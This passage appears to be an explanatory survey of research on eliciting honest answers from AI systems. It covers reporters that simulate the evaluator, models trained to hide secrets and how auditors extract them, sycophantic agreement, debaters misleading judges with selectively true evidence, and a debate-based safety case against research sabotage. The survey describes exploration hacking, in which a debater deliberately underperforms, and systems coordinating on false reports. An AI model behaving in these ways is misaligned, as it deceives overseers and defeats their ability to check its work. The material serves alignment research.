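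Developers could also reward something other than the answers. For example, they could penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a model of a person's reasoning. But translation may become more complicated as the predictor grows, while the model of the person does not have to, so the penalty could end up favouring the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could pass that test by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

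These are worst-case arguments, in which one conceivable system is enough to defeat a proposal. They don't show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator.

### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn part of this argument into a proof. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the system considers most likely. In symbols, the answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if, for every other possible answer *y*′,

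Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the system observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y*′ | what the system observes)

where Pr stands for the system's own probabilities. A system that gives the tests a 70% chance of passing is honest when it answers that they pass, even if they fail.

With enough information and ability, a system's best guesses are always right, so its honest answers are also the true ones. That makes it tempting to reward true answers and hope for honesty. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about an evaluator that rewards whatever answer it believes to be right:

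- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn their pattern, every system that earns the highest possible reward simulates the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator.

The second result assumes that the training method does not favour any of the top-scoring systems over the others. Real training does favour some, for instance simpler ones, though either the honest system or the simulator could be the simpler one. The proof also covers only feedback on behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal activity.

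For some claims, the overseer doesn't need an honest report. Zhang and colleagues propose accepting a claim only after it has passed enough checks, and giving the system's explanation no weight of its own. One of their examples is a claim that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. The overseer can pick a random list *r* of zeros and ones and compare A(B*r*) with C*r*, which takes much less work than multiplying the tables. If C is wrong, each comparison has at least a 50% chance of exposing the error, whatever the system says, so a wrong C has at most a 1/32 chance (about 3%) of passing five such comparisons. More checks also give the overseer more chances to make a mistake. The owner of the diamond has no comparable test as long as the camera is the only evidence.

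### Getting a model to reveal a secret

To score a method for recovering hidden knowledge, researchers need to know the secret already. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denied knowing the user's gender. Another gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. A third followed coded instructions but refused to reveal what the instructions were.

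A smaller AI model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret using different methods. The most effective was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation also worked well, possibly because the models had learned to keep the secret only when writing the assistant's side. Methods that read the model's internal activity also helped consistently, but not as much. One of them, the logit lens, shows which words a model would favour if its processing stopped at a middle layer.

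Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, and in the gender test it only had to choose between two options. An overseer who doesn't suspect that a system is hiding a failed test has no such hint. Prefilling can also produce false confessions, since a model made to continue from "The test that failed is" may well name a test even if all of them passed. The overseer should therefore use the answer to decide what to check and not treat it as proof of failure.

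In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model, Qwen2.5-7B, to report what it knew. The model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Each training prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed, expressed as a number *s* between 0.5 and 1.5. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, so agreeing brought a higher reward whenever *s* was above 1. After training, they told the model that the evaluator could not be swayed at all, a description it had never seen in training.

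| Training | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Same rewards, no description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Same rewards, with the description | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages don't show that six of the nine training runs with the description worked, while three left the model about as agreeable as before. If false agreement stayed near 47% in those three, it must have fallen to about 9% in the others. An overseer would need problems with known answers to tell whether a particular run had worked.

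The experiment was also easier than the vault problem because Harris and colleagues knew every sum, so they could set rewards that favoured the true answer whenever *s* was below 1. The vault's owner can't reward the true answer in this way when the picture looks perfect.

### When the system has no matching concept

An honest system can still fail to answer if it doesn't represent the situation in the overseer's terms. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things and properties someone uses to describe the world. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI system's model of the world and a human's.

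Some mismatches are easy to bridge. The vault's predictor might record what is at every point in space, while the owner thinks of locations such as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". A short program can find the diamond's coordinates and look up which place contains them. If the predictor instead tracks atoms, the translation must first identify objects from those atoms. A system might also predict how crowds behave using abstractions that leave out individuals' beliefs, which would make it hard to work out from it what one person believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the system's internal quantities don't correspond to any concept people would recognise.

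Suppose a monitor predicts that a server will fail tomorrow, based on a pattern across 300 measurements that doesn't match any fault engineers have named. The overseer asks whether the disk is failing, and the monitor says yes. It may only be predicting what an engineer would say after seeing the same measurements. The overseer can check tomorrow whether the server failed, and a record of how often such predictions come true will show how far to trust them. But that record won't show whether replacing the disk would help.

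Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be if a question refers to something that has no counterpart in the system's model. They leave this problem out by assuming that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to questions with an unambiguous answer, such as whether a diamond is in a room.

### True statements chosen to mislead

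A system can also give the overseer a false belief without making a false statement. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* distinguishes a correct verdict from a safe interaction. Even if the judge reaches the right answer to the question under debate, the interaction is safe only if the debater can't also use it to pursue some other aim, such as influencing what the judge believes about a different question.

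The paper's example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater arguing this is also trying to convince the judge that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can prove that the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that points to neglect.

Suppose the bridge has ten defects, any three of which prove that it is unsafe. Five of them, such as rusted bolts, are twice as likely if the owner neglected maintenance as if heavy lorries overloaded the bridge. The other five, such as bent beams, are twice as likely if lorries overloaded it. A judge who starts at 50% on neglect and sees all ten defects will stay at 50%, because the two groups cancel out. The debater shows three defects from the neglect group. If the judge treats them as a typical sample, the odds of neglect become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. The judge correctly concludes that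 the bridge is unsafe, and every statement is true, but the owner may face a lawsuit that the full evidence doesn't support.

The opposing debater is unlikely to correct this, because it is arguing that the bridge is safe and mentioning the bent beams would hurt its case. The judge could ask for a complete list of defects, or hold a separate debate about the cause before blaming anyone.

The paper also proves a result for doubly-efficient debate, in which the prover states a probability at each step. A prover can shift every probability slightly, up or down, depending on a hidden fact. The protocol tolerates small errors, so a shift of less than 1/(16*d*) hardly changes the prover's chance of winning. Here *d* is about 150 times *K*, the constant that measures how sensitive the conclusion is to such errors. The information that the debate reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion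 to

*h* · min(1, Δ²*T*)

where *h* is the initial uncertainty about the fact in bits, Δ is the shift and *T* is the number of steps. For *K* = 1, the largest tolerated shift is about 0.04 percentage points, and Δ²*T* reaches 1 after roughly 5.8 million steps. Small shifts therefore matter mainly in very long computations.

As a partial remedy, the paper lets the opponent challenge a steady drift across a window of *W* steps, even if no single probability is far enough off to challenge. This exposes shifts of about 1/(*d*√*W*), or 0.007 percentage points for a window of 10,000 steps. A prover with a drift that large would win at most 1 time in 150, while an unbiased prover with a true claim would still win at least 60% of the time. Checking the window takes the judge more work. The remedy is purely theoretical, and it wouldn't stop a debater from choosing rusted bolts over bent beams.

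### What a safety case for debate has to assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) wrote one for the UK AI Security Institute about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. They define honesty as giving correct answers, which Friedl and colleagues would call truthfulness. They argue that debate training rewards correct answers and that continued training during use keeps the error rate low.

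| Assumption | How it could fail | Proposed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments are mostly right | People share a bias that a debater can exploit | Hold trial debates with known answers, give judges better tools, and let debaters block questions that people tend to misjudge |
| A model that stands in for human judges matches them | It deliberately misrepresents their views | Test whether it is capable of such deception |
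| Debaters try the strategies that would win | A debater avoids a strategy so that training can't reinforce it | Estimate how much reward the debater is giving up |
| Step-by-step argument leads to the truth | A debater changes the meaning of a term between subclaims | Combine the protocol with cross-examination |
| Small errors don't change the conclusion | The argument is fragile | Return no answer |

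The case also needs a protocol that can handle obfuscated arguments, and Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate for this. Two systems might also coordinate on the same false report, and their agreement would then be no evidence that the report is true.

Random mistakes by human judges should average out over many debates, but shared biases won't. Buhl and colleagues expect less moral and emotional bias in questions about AI research than elsewhere. That may be true, but a judge can be fooled without such biases. The solver trained by Kenton and colleagues learned to fool an AI judge on maths problems, where they hardly matter. Trial debates can measure human error only where someone knows the answer, and people may make different mistakes on questions nobody can check.

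The assumption about strategies is necessary because training can only reinforce behaviour that a debater tries. Suppose a debater wins 60% of its debates with evasive arguments and would win 90% with honest ones. If it never tries the honest arguments, its win rate will level off at 60%, and the developers may conclude that training has finished. Researchers call this exploration hacking when the debater avoids the honest arguments deliberately.

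Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect whether a debater is playing worse than it could. Developers could draw many answers from a model they trust and check whether the best ones earn more reward than the debater's. They could also keep one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was already playing well. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to guarantee exploration, and call this a major gap.

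As an extra check, the company uses the agent's final research paper only if it passes several debates. Repeated debates add little protection against an error that exploits a bias they all share. Buhl and colleagues also note that asking whether a paper contains untrue claims might miss true but misleading ones, such as the selected evidence about the bridge. Debating the agent's individual actions while it prepares the paper would reduce this risk somewhat, but they expect to need other methods too.

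The safety case applies only where a few errors can't cause serious harm. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, and the company resets it after each task. If 1% of its actions are harmful and a task takes 1,000 actions, the company should expect about ten harmful ones. That might be acceptable if successful sabotage takes 50 harmful actions, but not if it takes five, or if the agent can continue a plan from one task to the next. Buhl and colleagues did not think the techniques available in 2025 could support a strong safety case of this kind.
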